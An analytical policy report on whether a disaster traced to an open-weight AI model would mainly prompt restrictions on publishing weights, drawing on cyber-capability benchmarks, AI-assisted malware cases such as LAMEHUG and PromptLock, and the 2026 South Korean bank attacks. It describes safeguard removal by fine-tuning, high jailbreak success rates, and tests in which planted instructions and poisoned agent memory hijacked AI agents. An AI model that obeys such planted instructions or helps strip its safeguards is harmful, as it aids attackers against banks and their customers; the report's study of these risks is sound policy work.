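# Whether a disaster traced to an open-weight AI model would mainly restrict open release

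## What is an open-weight model, and what could a government do after a disaster?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the most capable ones, and American companies, including Amazon and OpenAI, publish others. Outsiders can use a closed model only through servers that its developer or a partner runs. The difference matters for public safety because nobody can recall a model's parameters once others have downloaded them.

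Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who value openness, warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that "one misuse could end openness altogether". This is a forecast about how governments would react, and they could react differently. After an attack, a government might put new duties on every AI developer, keep foreign models off its own networks, or order banks and hospitals to improve their defenses.

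### Weights, copies and further training

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts them, in an expensive run on many chips, until the model performs well. To publish the weights, a developer uploads a set of large files to a site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Anyone can then download the files and run the model on suitable chips. A small model runs on a laptop, while the largest need a server with several AI chips, which a company or a criminal group can rent. In either case, the model runs without any further connection to the developer.

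An open-weight release is usually less open than open-source software. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often withhold the training data and the full code, so an outsider cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly limits misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

People usually change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its weights by continuing the training on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might do this to teach a model its own terminology. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of these "uncensored" models, according to Özcan and colleagues. They include hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had held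 back in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for something harmless. The fine-tuned version is a derivative model, often with a new name and publisher.

Licence terms do little to prevent any of this. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

### What a developer can do after misuse

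Suppose an attacker uses a closed model to write code for a break-in. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can search its logs, close the attacker's accounts, give the records to the police and adjust its filters to catch similar requests. If all that fails, it can withdraw the model from everyone. These measures don't make closed models safe. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body for advanced AI, described an automated way to generate jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and reported that it worked against the best-defended systems. But the developer of a closed model can still take these steps when it learns of a jailbreak.

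An open-weight developer mostly cannot control a model after releasing it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the abilities a developer gives up on release: detecting misuse, repairing safeguards, controlling who has access and withdrawing the model. The developer cannot regain these abilities. It can take down its own download page, but other copies remain. It can publish a repaired version, but attackers have no reason to install it.

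That leaves the period before publication as the time to act. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) announced on August 14, 2026 that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks. It wanted time to strengthen the controls because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, which is a reason for some caution, but the security company Irregular found much the same thing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*,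 reports that the released model refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attack assignments.

Many users of open-weight models pay a hosting company to run the model for them. The host sees their requests and can keep logs and close accounts, much as a closed developer can. An attacker can avoid the host by running a private copy, but not all attackers will be careful enough to do so.

### How capable open-weight models are

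In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in the skills needed for cyberattacks. It estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. The tasks range in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each one. The best open-weight model at the time, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and similar in overall ability to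 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

AISI's upper figure comes from simulated company networks. In one, "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats this as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they contain no defenders who might notice the intruder. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, against roughly $85 with either Opus model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by late July the leading American closed models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, against 17 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

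GLM-5.3 then took the open-weight lead in cyber skills. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of the 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company has recorded for an open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a cyber index, on which GLM-5.3 scores 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That falls between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models score 171. Barry puts the open-weight lag at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

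The apparent widening of the gap since AISI's estimate of four to seven months is probably an effect of how the lag was counted. AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch counted back from October. GPT-5.4 came out only about five months before GLM-5.3 was announced in August. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows how much the choice of date matters. On a general index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though the model had not changed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the later date. Epoch AI estimated that the average lag in general ability was four months in early 2026.

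All of these figures are uncertain. Some of Epoch's scores rest on only a few tests. In a separate bug-finding exercise, Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined, so tests built on public code may overstate the model's skill. Irregular had seen the same memorisation in closed models, so it distorts the comparison between open and closed models less than it distorts the absolute scores. Every comparison also leaves out any stronger models that the laboratories have not released.

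A lag of some months gives defenders time to prepare, which is AISI's main reason for measuring it. The lag also means that by the time attackers can download a model with a given ability, at least one closed developer has probably had such a model for months. After a disaster, lawmakers could therefore blame the company that published the weights, or the whole industry for developing the ability with too few controls.

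### Six possible responses

The measures a government could take differ in whom they bind and when they apply. The legal instruments behind them also vary by country.

| Response | What it does | Whom it binds | At what moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release restriction | Forbids the publication of weights, or requires a licence for it | The developer, and anyone who publishes a derivative model | Before the weights go online |
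| Export control | Requires a government licence before weights or related technology go to foreign countries or persons | Developers and other holders under the country's jurisdiction | Before the transfer |
| Use restriction | Stops or discourages organisations from running or hosting certain models, often by nationality | Public agencies, companies and hosts inside the country | When they install, run or offer the model |
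| All-developer duties | Require testing, reporting and security for every sufficiently capable model | Open-weight and closed developers alike | During training, before release and, where the developer still has control, afterwards |
| Duties on victims and hosts | Require likely targets to fix flaws and report attacks, and hosts to check customers and keep logs | Banks, hospitals, utilities and hosting companies | Before an attack, and in the hours and days after it |
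| Upstream measures | Limit the inputs to training, such as advanced chips | Chip makers, cloud companies and others who supply developers | Before or during training |

Upstream measures can also include limits on distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. These limits may place obligations on the closed developers whose models others copy.

For publicly downloadable models, export controls and release restrictions are nearly the same. A developer who needs a licence to send weights abroad also needs one, in practice, to publish them, because people in other countries can download a file from an open website as soon as it appears. Neither measure gives a government much direct power over a developer in another country. To act against a foreign model, it has to work through its own agencies, companies and hosts, or through the foreign developer's supply of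 chips.

The responses also differ in timing. The model that caused the disaster is already on thousands of machines, and a release restriction applies only to future models. A use restriction covers existing copies, but attackers won't obey it as law-abiding organisations will. Duties on victims depend least on the model, because a bank that has fixed a flaw is safer from any attacker who relies on that flaw, whatever software the attacker runs. Chip controls are the slowest to take effect, since they affect models that nobody has trained yet.

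A duty that applies to all developers can still burden open developers more than closed ones, depending on what it requires. Both can test a model before release, but only a closed developer can monitor how customers use the model or switch it off. The burden of a law that required continuous monitoring would therefore fall almost entirely on open release.

Governments can also combine these measures. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for release as models become more capable, with some weights available only to verified users, together with better defences for power grids and tighter screening of DNA orders. The release conditions are a graded restriction, while the defences and screening put duties on likely victims and on suppliers of dangerous materials.

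### What "mainly restrict open release" would have to mean

A government will probably do several things after a disaster, so almost any forecast of its response could look partly right afterwards. The forecast that it would mainly restrict open release therefore needs a test it could fail. A reasonable test is whether the first binding measure the affected country adopts in response names published weights and leaves closed developers' duties unchanged.

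"Binding" means a law, regulation or order backed by a penalty. Hearings, speeches and voluntary pledges do not count. Focusing on the first measure can mislead, because an emergency order may be narrow only because officials lacked broader powers at the time. It therefore makes sense to check again after about a year. If a broad law on all frontier developers has overtaken the early order by then, the response was not mainly about open release. The one-year mark is a judgement, and another interval might work as well.

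Requiring a licence to publish the weights of any model above a set level of cyber skill would clearly meet the condition. Compulsory testing of all models above that level, open or closed, clearly would not, even if open-weight developers objected to it more than others did. A ban on Chinese models in government offices would not meet it either, because it is based on nationality and would still let American companies publish their models' weights.

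Laws with neutral wording are harder to classify. Suppose a law requires every developer to be able to withdraw its model within a day. Closed developers can already do this, but no open-weight developer can, so the law prohibits open release without mentioning it. Such a law counts as a release restriction if it would not require anything new from the developer of an equally capable closed model.

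According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, and it reportedly does not yet cover open ones. If Washington merely invited open-weight developers to join after a disaster, that would extend the framework without imposing any binding requirement. A compulsory review for both groups would apply to all developers, so it wouldn't count as mainly restricting open release. The forecast would come true only if the review became compulsory for open-weight models and stayed voluntary for closed ones.

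## Could investigators trace an attack to an open-weight model?

A forecast about disasters traced to open-weight models depends on whether investigators can trace them. The developer of a closed model can search its logs, but if attackers run an open-weight model on their own machine, investigators have to rely on the evidence the attackers leave behind.

### What closed developers can see

Developers of closed models can sometimes reconstruct an attack from their own logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that an Iranian state group asked Gemini, Google's closed model, for help with a script. The script contained an encryption key and the address of a server from which the group controlled its malware, and these details helped Google disrupt the campaign. Google also found PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that called Gemini to rewrite its code to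 evade antivirus software. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device, and disabled the assets behind it.

Even a full log of an attack may not identify the attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly access the best models through intermediaries that hide the attackers' identities or through large numbers of automatically created accounts.

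### Traces of a privately run model

The output of a privately run model may contain no clue to its origin. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers can switch off any watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as a model's output.

The attacker's computer would provide the best evidence. An investigator can compare the weights on a seized disk with the published ones and identify the exact release, unless the attacker has fine-tuned the model. Any saved prompts would show what the attacker asked for. But police have to find the machine first, and it may be a rented server the attacker has already wiped, or one in a country that won't cooperate.

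Several recent traces began with servers that attackers had left open to the internet. In 2026, the security company Hunt.io published *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, an investigation that started from five exposed folders. The investigators linked the folders to a single campaign because the same proxy address and accounts appeared repeatedly in the files. The folders showed that the operator had divided the work among Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek models. CrowdStrike, another security company, found similar records on the servers behind the 2026 attacks on South Korean banks.

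*Fines won't fix problem* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lim Jong-in, a former cybersecurity adviser to South Korea's president, who believes that AI agents "leave almost no traces". CrowdStrike's discovery suggests that this claim is too strong, at least for careless attackers. The software that runs an agent can keep a written history of each session, and investigators may learn more from that than from a human intruder's activity. But Lim was mainly talking about identifying the culprits, and knowing which model they used may not help much with that.

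Malware can also contain evidence, because a program that calls a hosted model usually carries an access key for the service and the prompts it will send. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search for such keys in a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for checking. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, but searching for keys and prompts uncovered previously unknown malware.

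If attackers use a hosting company, investigators can ask it for logs, but these may lead only to a middleman. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that in the South Korean case, CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller.

Sometimes the only clue is the style of the code. In May 2026 Google's researchers described a criminal group's program for exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The researchers were highly confident that an AI model had helped, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini and did not name another.

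### LAMEHUG: a Chinese model and Russian hackers

In July 2025, Ukrainian government bodies received emails that appeared to come from a ministry representative and had malware attached. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) is the official account by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian state agency that includes the national computer emergency team, CERT-UA. CERT-UA named the malware LAMEHUG. It gathered information about the victim's computer, searched common folders for documents and sent copies to the attackers. LAMEHUG contained descriptions of these steps in ordinary language and relied on an AI model to turn the descriptions into commands, whereas most malware contains ready-made commands.

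According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, CERT-UA's alert identified the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which the malware reached through Hugging Face's servers. SSSCIP did not name the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the same model and route, and thought the attackers had probably used stolen access tokens. This was the first time Google's researchers had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

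The model was easy to identify because the attackers had not run it themselves. The malware had to contain instructions for reaching Hugging Face and selecting a model there. If the malware had called a private server instead, investigators might have learned from the files only that some model was involved.

CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. SSSCIP mentioned neither Alibaba, which had published the model, nor Hugging Face, which had run it. The case does not appear to have led to any rule on open-weight models.

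### PromptLock: a false alarm about ransomware

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI had released earlier that month, through Ollama, software for running models on one's own hardware. The model wrote the scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. ESET found the samples on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site. It had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and suspected that it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

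PromptLock turned out to be a university prototype. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that a team at New York University had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, and that the US government partly funded the research. ESET had known only that the uploader was in the United States. It updated its announcement on September 3, after the researchers got in touch.

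Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ransomware 3.0* that they chose open models because cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and may suspend the account that sends them. The researchers also wanted to show what anyone with ordinary hardware could do with a downloaded model.

ESET could name the model at once, but it did not know who had written the PromptLock malware. After a real attack, OpenAI's model could likewise be in the headlines for weeks before police had a suspect. A government under pressure to act might then find the model's publisher an easier target than an unknown attacker. PromptLock is no evidence of this, since it harmed nobody and does not seem to have led to any new rule. CyberScoop's reporter criticised weak safeguards in new models from OpenAI and xAI and the Trump administration's low prioritisation of AI safety, a complaint more about the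 industry than about published weights.

### Why misuse of open models is harder to see

The public learns about misuse of closed models largely from the companies that make them. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. Alibaba could not publish a similar report about private copies of Qwen. Misuse of a privately run model usually comes to light only if the attacker is careless or the police seize a machine.

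The public record therefore probably understates the misuse of open-weight models by an unknown amount. Some detection methods add to the undercount. Security Affairs reports that most attackers use commercial AI services, so their malware must contain identifiable keys. But searching for keys misses malware that runs a local model, which doesn't need one. Searching for prompts can find this malware if the prompts are in the file. Neither method helps if the attacker used a private model beforehand to write ordinary malware.

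The known cases are also a poor guide to the skill of people who use open-weight models. Someone who leaves session histories on an open server is more likely to appear in a security company's report than someone who encrypts the disk and deletes the logs. Closed developers' reports have a different weakness, because each company decides what to disclose and benefits from showing that it catches abuse.

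After a disaster, police and intelligence agencies would search far harder than they do after a routine data theft. They could demand logs from hosting companies and ask every developer of closed models to check its own. If none of those developers found anything, suspicion would fall on an open-weight model. But this would be weak evidence, because stolen accounts and resellers can hide an attack among legitimate requests, and every developer would have a reason to clear itself.

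### What "traced to" can mean

A report that investigators traced an attack to a model could mean that the attackers used the model, that it carried out most of the tasks involved, or that the attack would have failed without it. Each claim needs different evidence, and a government that confused them could restrict a model that had made little difference to the attack.

A file or a log entry can show that the attackers used a model, but in LAMEHUG's case it shows little else. The model wrote short commands for collecting documents, while people took over an email account, wrote the malware and arranged the servers that received the stolen files.

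Investigators usually need detailed session records to show that a model carried out most of an attack. CrowdStrike recovered such records in the South Korean case. When Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, asked the company's Adam Meyers what AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker to do, Meyers replied, "All of it." He was referring to AI in general. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the attacker combined a Chinese AI hacking tool with a DeepSeek model and, for some sessions, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Even if AI did all the technical work, investigators would need further analysis to determine how much any one model contributed.

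Showing that an attack would have failed without the model is even harder, because it depends on what the attacker would have done instead. In *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, the security company Wiz examined LAMEHUG and several similar cases from 2025 and found nothing in them that required an AI model during the attack. The attackers could have generated the code in advance and packed it into the malware, which would have worked better because they could have tested it first. Wiz's argument doesn't settle whether they would have needed AI to write the code, but a state hacking group seems unlikely to have needed it for commands as simple as LAMEHUG's.

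An attack can also have more than one necessary cause. Meyers believed that AI gave the South Korean attacker the ability to carry out the attacks, and that they succeeded because the banks' systems were badly protected. A lawmaker who accepted both explanations could reasonably regulate the models, the banks or both.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a technology adds beyond what other tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, made the idea central to the debate about open-weight models. They argued that the help an open model gives an attacker should be judged against what the attacker could do with closed models or older technology, such as a search engine.

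In the method proposed by Kapoor and colleagues, an analyst picks a specific threat and assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk from open models, considers how easily defenders could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, from cyberattacks to bioweapons, and found that most had not made the full comparison. The research at the time was too limited to establish how much risk open models added.

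The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the US Commerce Department, adopted this approach in a July 2024 report and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. OpenAI took a similar approach before releasing gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, compared the result with existing models and judged that the release would add little risk.

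One problem with this reasoning is that the baseline changes with each release. If developers compare each model only with those already available, every release in a long series can look nearly harmless while the total risk rises considerably. After a disaster, the model's publisher could truthfully say that a slightly older one would have done almost as well. Lawmakers might take this as a defence of the publisher, or as a reason to restrict the whole series.

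The evidence on how much risk open models add has also changed since 2024. In mid-2026 Lawfare reported that they were speeding up skilled hackers' work and the search for software flaws, although they could not yet run an entire campaign by themselves. It also described a hacker who had used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. If attackers can do this much with closed models, an open-weight model of similar skill adds less risk than its abilities alone would suggest. The risk it adds grows as closed developers get better at stopping attackers.

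## What followed the attacks on South Korean banks in 2026?

A series of data thefts from South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026 is the closest real case to the disaster in the forecast. The attacker probably used an AI agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a long task with little human help. The agent ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Korean officials responded by inspecting the banks, questioning their chief executives and planning to let the banks use more AI to defend themselves. No Korean official appears to have proposed restricting open-weight models.

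### The thefts and the fall in deposits

The first breach came to light on September 30 at Shinhan Bank, one of the country's five largest commercial banks. It exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) describes much smaller leaks at two other large banks, KB Kookmin (119 customers) and Hana (89). Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach that affected 40,000 people, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026).

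On October 14 the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's main financial regulator, counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records. The firms included savings banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses. Some records contained resident registration numbers, which serve as national identity numbers, but regulators had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked, as Park (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*.

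The totals kept growing. According to *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026), 37 companies reported 40 incidents between September 30 and November 3. The incidents exposed more than 473,000 records, and at least 1 billion won (about $0.7 million) was stolen. These figures cover all the security incidents that financial firms reported in those weeks, so one attacker may not be responsible for all of them. In mid-October the FSC was still investigating whether a single group had carried out even the first 16 breaches.

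Customers may have reacted more strongly than the thefts alone would explain. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell 3% at the five largest banks, from 675.5 trillion won on September 30 to 655.4 trillion on October 11, a drop of about $15 billion. Fixed-term deposits at the same banks also fell, by more than 2.7 trillion won, so customers had not simply moved the money into term accounts.

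Park links the fall to the breaches, but the only evidence is the timing. Demand deposits also rise and fall with paydays, tax dates and share prices. The total includes Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, which reported no customer data breaches in this wave. Separate figures for each bank would be better evidence, because worried customers would presumably have left the breached banks first. The case is more serious if fear of hacking drove most of the withdrawals, because the attacks would then have led customers to withdraw about 20,000 times as much money as the thieves are known to have stolen.

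### What CrowdStrike found

CrowdStrike published its findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). ARTEX is an open-source program for automated security testing, which a Chinese security engineer had put on the code-sharing site GitHub earlier in the year. It has to connect to a separate AI model. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek among the models ARTEX can use.

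The attacker had set up ARTEX to run mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. For other work, the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, connected to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and to Grok 4.6, a closed American model. According to several news accounts, the attacker asked "Claude" where criminals sell stolen Korean data. Because Claude Code was running other companies' models, these accounts leave it unclear whether the answer came from Anthropic's own model.

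This mixture makes it hard to call the case an attack by an open-weight model. DeepSeek and Zhipu publish weights, but the attacker probably used a reseller and so didn't need to download them. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and sold access on the same terms, the attack could have happened in much the same way. Publication may still have helped indirectly, because anyone can host a published model and sell access without the developer's checks on customers, and the reseller may have done this.

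The findings also do not show that the attacker needed DeepSeek in particular. ARTEX works with several models, so a user who loses access to one can connect another. Switching to a closed model might not have exposed the attacker, who was already using Grok, apparently without being stopped.

CrowdStrike judged with only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It inferred the language from the Chinese-language prompts and the choice of ARTEX, although anyone could download it. It inferred the motive from the questions about where to sell the data.

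In one session, the user gave more personal details when asking for help with a CV. They described a 26-year-old who had studied at South China University of Technology and lived in Maoming, in Guangdong province. But Lee (2026) points out in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter.

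South Korean police were cautious too. They had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks and believed that most of them hid the attacker's real traces. The country's financial supervisor linked addresses to at least 12 countries. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on October 8 that the authorities had not named or charged anyone. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposed hacking.

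The developer of ARTEX stopped updating it, complaining that "bad actors" had abused it, but this did not affect the copies already in circulation. On October 29, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a second campaign that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek. An espionage group had used them, along with another commercial model, against several high-value targets.

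### Pressure on the banks

President Lee Jae Myung ordered an immediate, high-level investigation, according to The News International's *South Korea orders emergency probe after AI-powered cyberattacks target major banks* (2026). On October 6 he said that AI now allowed people without specialised skills to hack easily, and promised staff and money to limit the damage. Police assigned 28 investigators to the case the same day. By then officials believed that the attacker had used a Chinese AI tool, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026).

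Regulators nevertheless concentrated on the victims. By October 8 they had checked 555 financial firms in 12 areas of security and found deficiencies at 130, or 23.4%. Some had not installed the latest security updates or did not monitor their systems around the clock. The problems were relatively common among electronic payment companies and online investment firms. Park does not report how many of the 16 breached firms were among the 130, so the figure shows poor security in the sector but does not prove that it caused the breaches.

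The findings still made it easy to blame the firms. Shin Jin-chang, the FSC's secretary general, called it "deeply troubling" that the firms still failed to meet basic requirements after repeated warnings, including some after a major breach at Lotte Card in 2025. The FSC said it would seek measures to hold chief executives and boards more accountable. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, also accepted some blame on the government's behalf, telling parliament that the government's response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

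On October 19 the heads of the five largest banks testified at a parliamentary audit, the first time since October 2022 that all five had appeared at the same one. Lee (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*, describes apologies from KB Kookmin and Shinhan and promises of larger security budgets. Hana's chief executive promised full compensation for any customer losses, though the bank had not confirmed any. The head of the Financial Supervisory Service, which oversees individual firms, promised a thorough investigation and measures to encourage more spending on security.

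Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, also wanted stronger defences. In a written interview with 전 and 한 (2026), *하정우 "AI 해킹에 국가 차원 공동 대응 필요…금융사 보안책임도 강화"*, he called for continuous checks of important infrastructure, shared information about threats and joint recovery drills. He argued that the state had to help because firms could not manage alone. He also wanted firms to take more responsibility for security, and to be judged by whether they had reduced their risk rather than whether they had passed an inspection.

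New legislation came more slowly. In November 2025, Yoo Dong-soo, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, had proposed an amendment to strengthen financial firms' investment in security. A parliamentary committee sent it to a subcommittee in March 2026, but the subcommittee had not discussed it by October 6, according to *해킹 예상됐는데… 보안강화법 10개월째 국회 표류* (구, 2026). Both main parties had also introduced bills to increase companies' security duties and stop them from concealing breaches. *금융사·대학 계속 털리는데…보호법은 '국회 계류 중'* (송, 2026) reported on October 27 that many of these bills were still in committee. Even security duties for the attacked companies, which both parties supported, had not become law within a month of the attacks.

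### Letting the banks use AI

The largest policy change under way by early November would loosen South Korea's network separation rule, which requires financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. South Korea introduced the rule in 2013, after a cyberattack paralysed the computers of several banks and broadcasters. The rule makes it harder for intruders to reach critical systems, but it also makes it hard for banks to use AI services that run on outside servers, including some that could help them detect an attack.

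In June 2026, before the thefts, regulators had begun to grant temporary exemptions for AI tools used in security. A lawmaker said at the parliamentary audit on October 8 that only 20 of the 49 eligible firms had applied (도, 2026, *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"*). The lawmaker blamed the terms, because the systems were expensive to build but an exemption lasted one year, with no provision for an extension. Small firms were also short of staff, with savings banks employing only about six security workers on average.

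The attacks first made regulators hesitate to ease the network separation rules. On October 4 the FSC's chairman urged firms to build AI defences against AI attacks, but two days later 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절*, accused the authorities of going back and forth on whether to ease the rules. At the audit on October 8, the chairman again supported easing them. On November 5 he announced a task force, which is due to produce a plan by the end of March 2027 to replace network separation with an AI-based security framework. Firms that manage cyber risks well would be allowed to switch first.

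Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, argued against abolishing the separation altogether. He told Park that it had kept intrusions from spreading to critical systems and that every new outside connection gives hackers another way in. He proposed setting the level of separation by how important the systems and data are.

The plan treats AI as part of the remedy, which gives the government a reason not to restrict models. In June, Anthropic had cut off overseas access to its most capable models, and Korean security companies had already learned how much they depended on foreign suppliers. 윤 (2026), in *"미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락"…韓 보안 진영, 독자 'AI 방패' 만든다*, describes the alarm this caused and the industry's plans to build its own defences. Downloaded open-weight models avoid this dependence and suit a separated network. A broad restriction on using them could therefore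 have deprived the banks of a useful tool while doing little to stop an attacker abroad.

### No move against open-weight models

Korean officials and lawmakers do not appear to have responded to the attacks by proposing limits on publishing weights, a ban on Chinese models or new duties for AI developers. A minor bill could have escaped notice, but Korean news outlets covered the attacks extensively and would probably have reported a proposal with serious support.

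The closest thing to a proposal about AI itself came from Kim Woo-young, a Democratic Party lawmaker, who said the country should consider emergency-stop and control systems. He had obtained test results from the South Korean government's AI Safety Institute, which had planted hostile instructions in material that AI agents would read. The agents resisted between 53.3% and 93.9% of these attacks on average, depending on the model. In another test, false information planted in the long-term memory of seven models led them to do what the attacker wanted 91.2% of the time, as 윤 (2026) reports in *은행 해킹에 AI 공격 우려 커지는데…정부 평가서도 "완전 차단 LLM 없어"*.

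These tests measured how easily an outsider can hijack someone else's agent, whereas the danger in the bank attacks came from a person using an agent as intended. Kim's proposal also did not single out open-weight models, but a compulsory emergency stop could burden them more if the law placed the duty on the developer rather than the organisation running the agent.

A U.S. House of Representatives report in November called the Korean case an early warning about Chinese models. Korean officials put much less emphasis on where the technology came from, although they had suspected a Chinese tool since the first week. A likely explanation is that Korean regulators were responsible for the breached banks and already had plans to improve their defences, while many in Congress already regarded Chinese AI as a threat.

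### How much the case can show

The Korean response is evidence against the strongest version of the forecast, that any serious misuse of an open-weight model will turn a government against openness. The attacks dominated financial news for weeks and drew in the president and parliament, yet even public calls for restrictions on open release are hard to find. The case also suggests that officials under pressure turn first to organisations they already supervise and plans they already have. The easing of network separation had begun in June, and the main security bill was almost a year old.

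The case has no result yet if the measure is the first binding rule a government adopts. As of early November, South Korea does not appear to have adopted any new binding rule in response. The accountability measures were still plans, and network separation remained in force. Regulators and parliament seem to have used existing powers to carry out the inspections and summon the bank chiefs. A one-year check would fall in autumn 2027. By then the task force should have finished its plan, and parliament may have passed some of the bills.

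The case is much weaker evidence of what would follow a disaster. The known thefts came to less than a million dollars, and nobody appears to have suffered physical harm. Apologies and larger security budgets may be enough after an attack of this size, but probably not after one that killed hospital patients or stopped payments across the country for a week. The inspections had also found poor security at many firms, so officials had an obvious target for criticism. After an attack on a well-defended power grid, blaming the victim would be harder, and the model's publisher might receive more attention.

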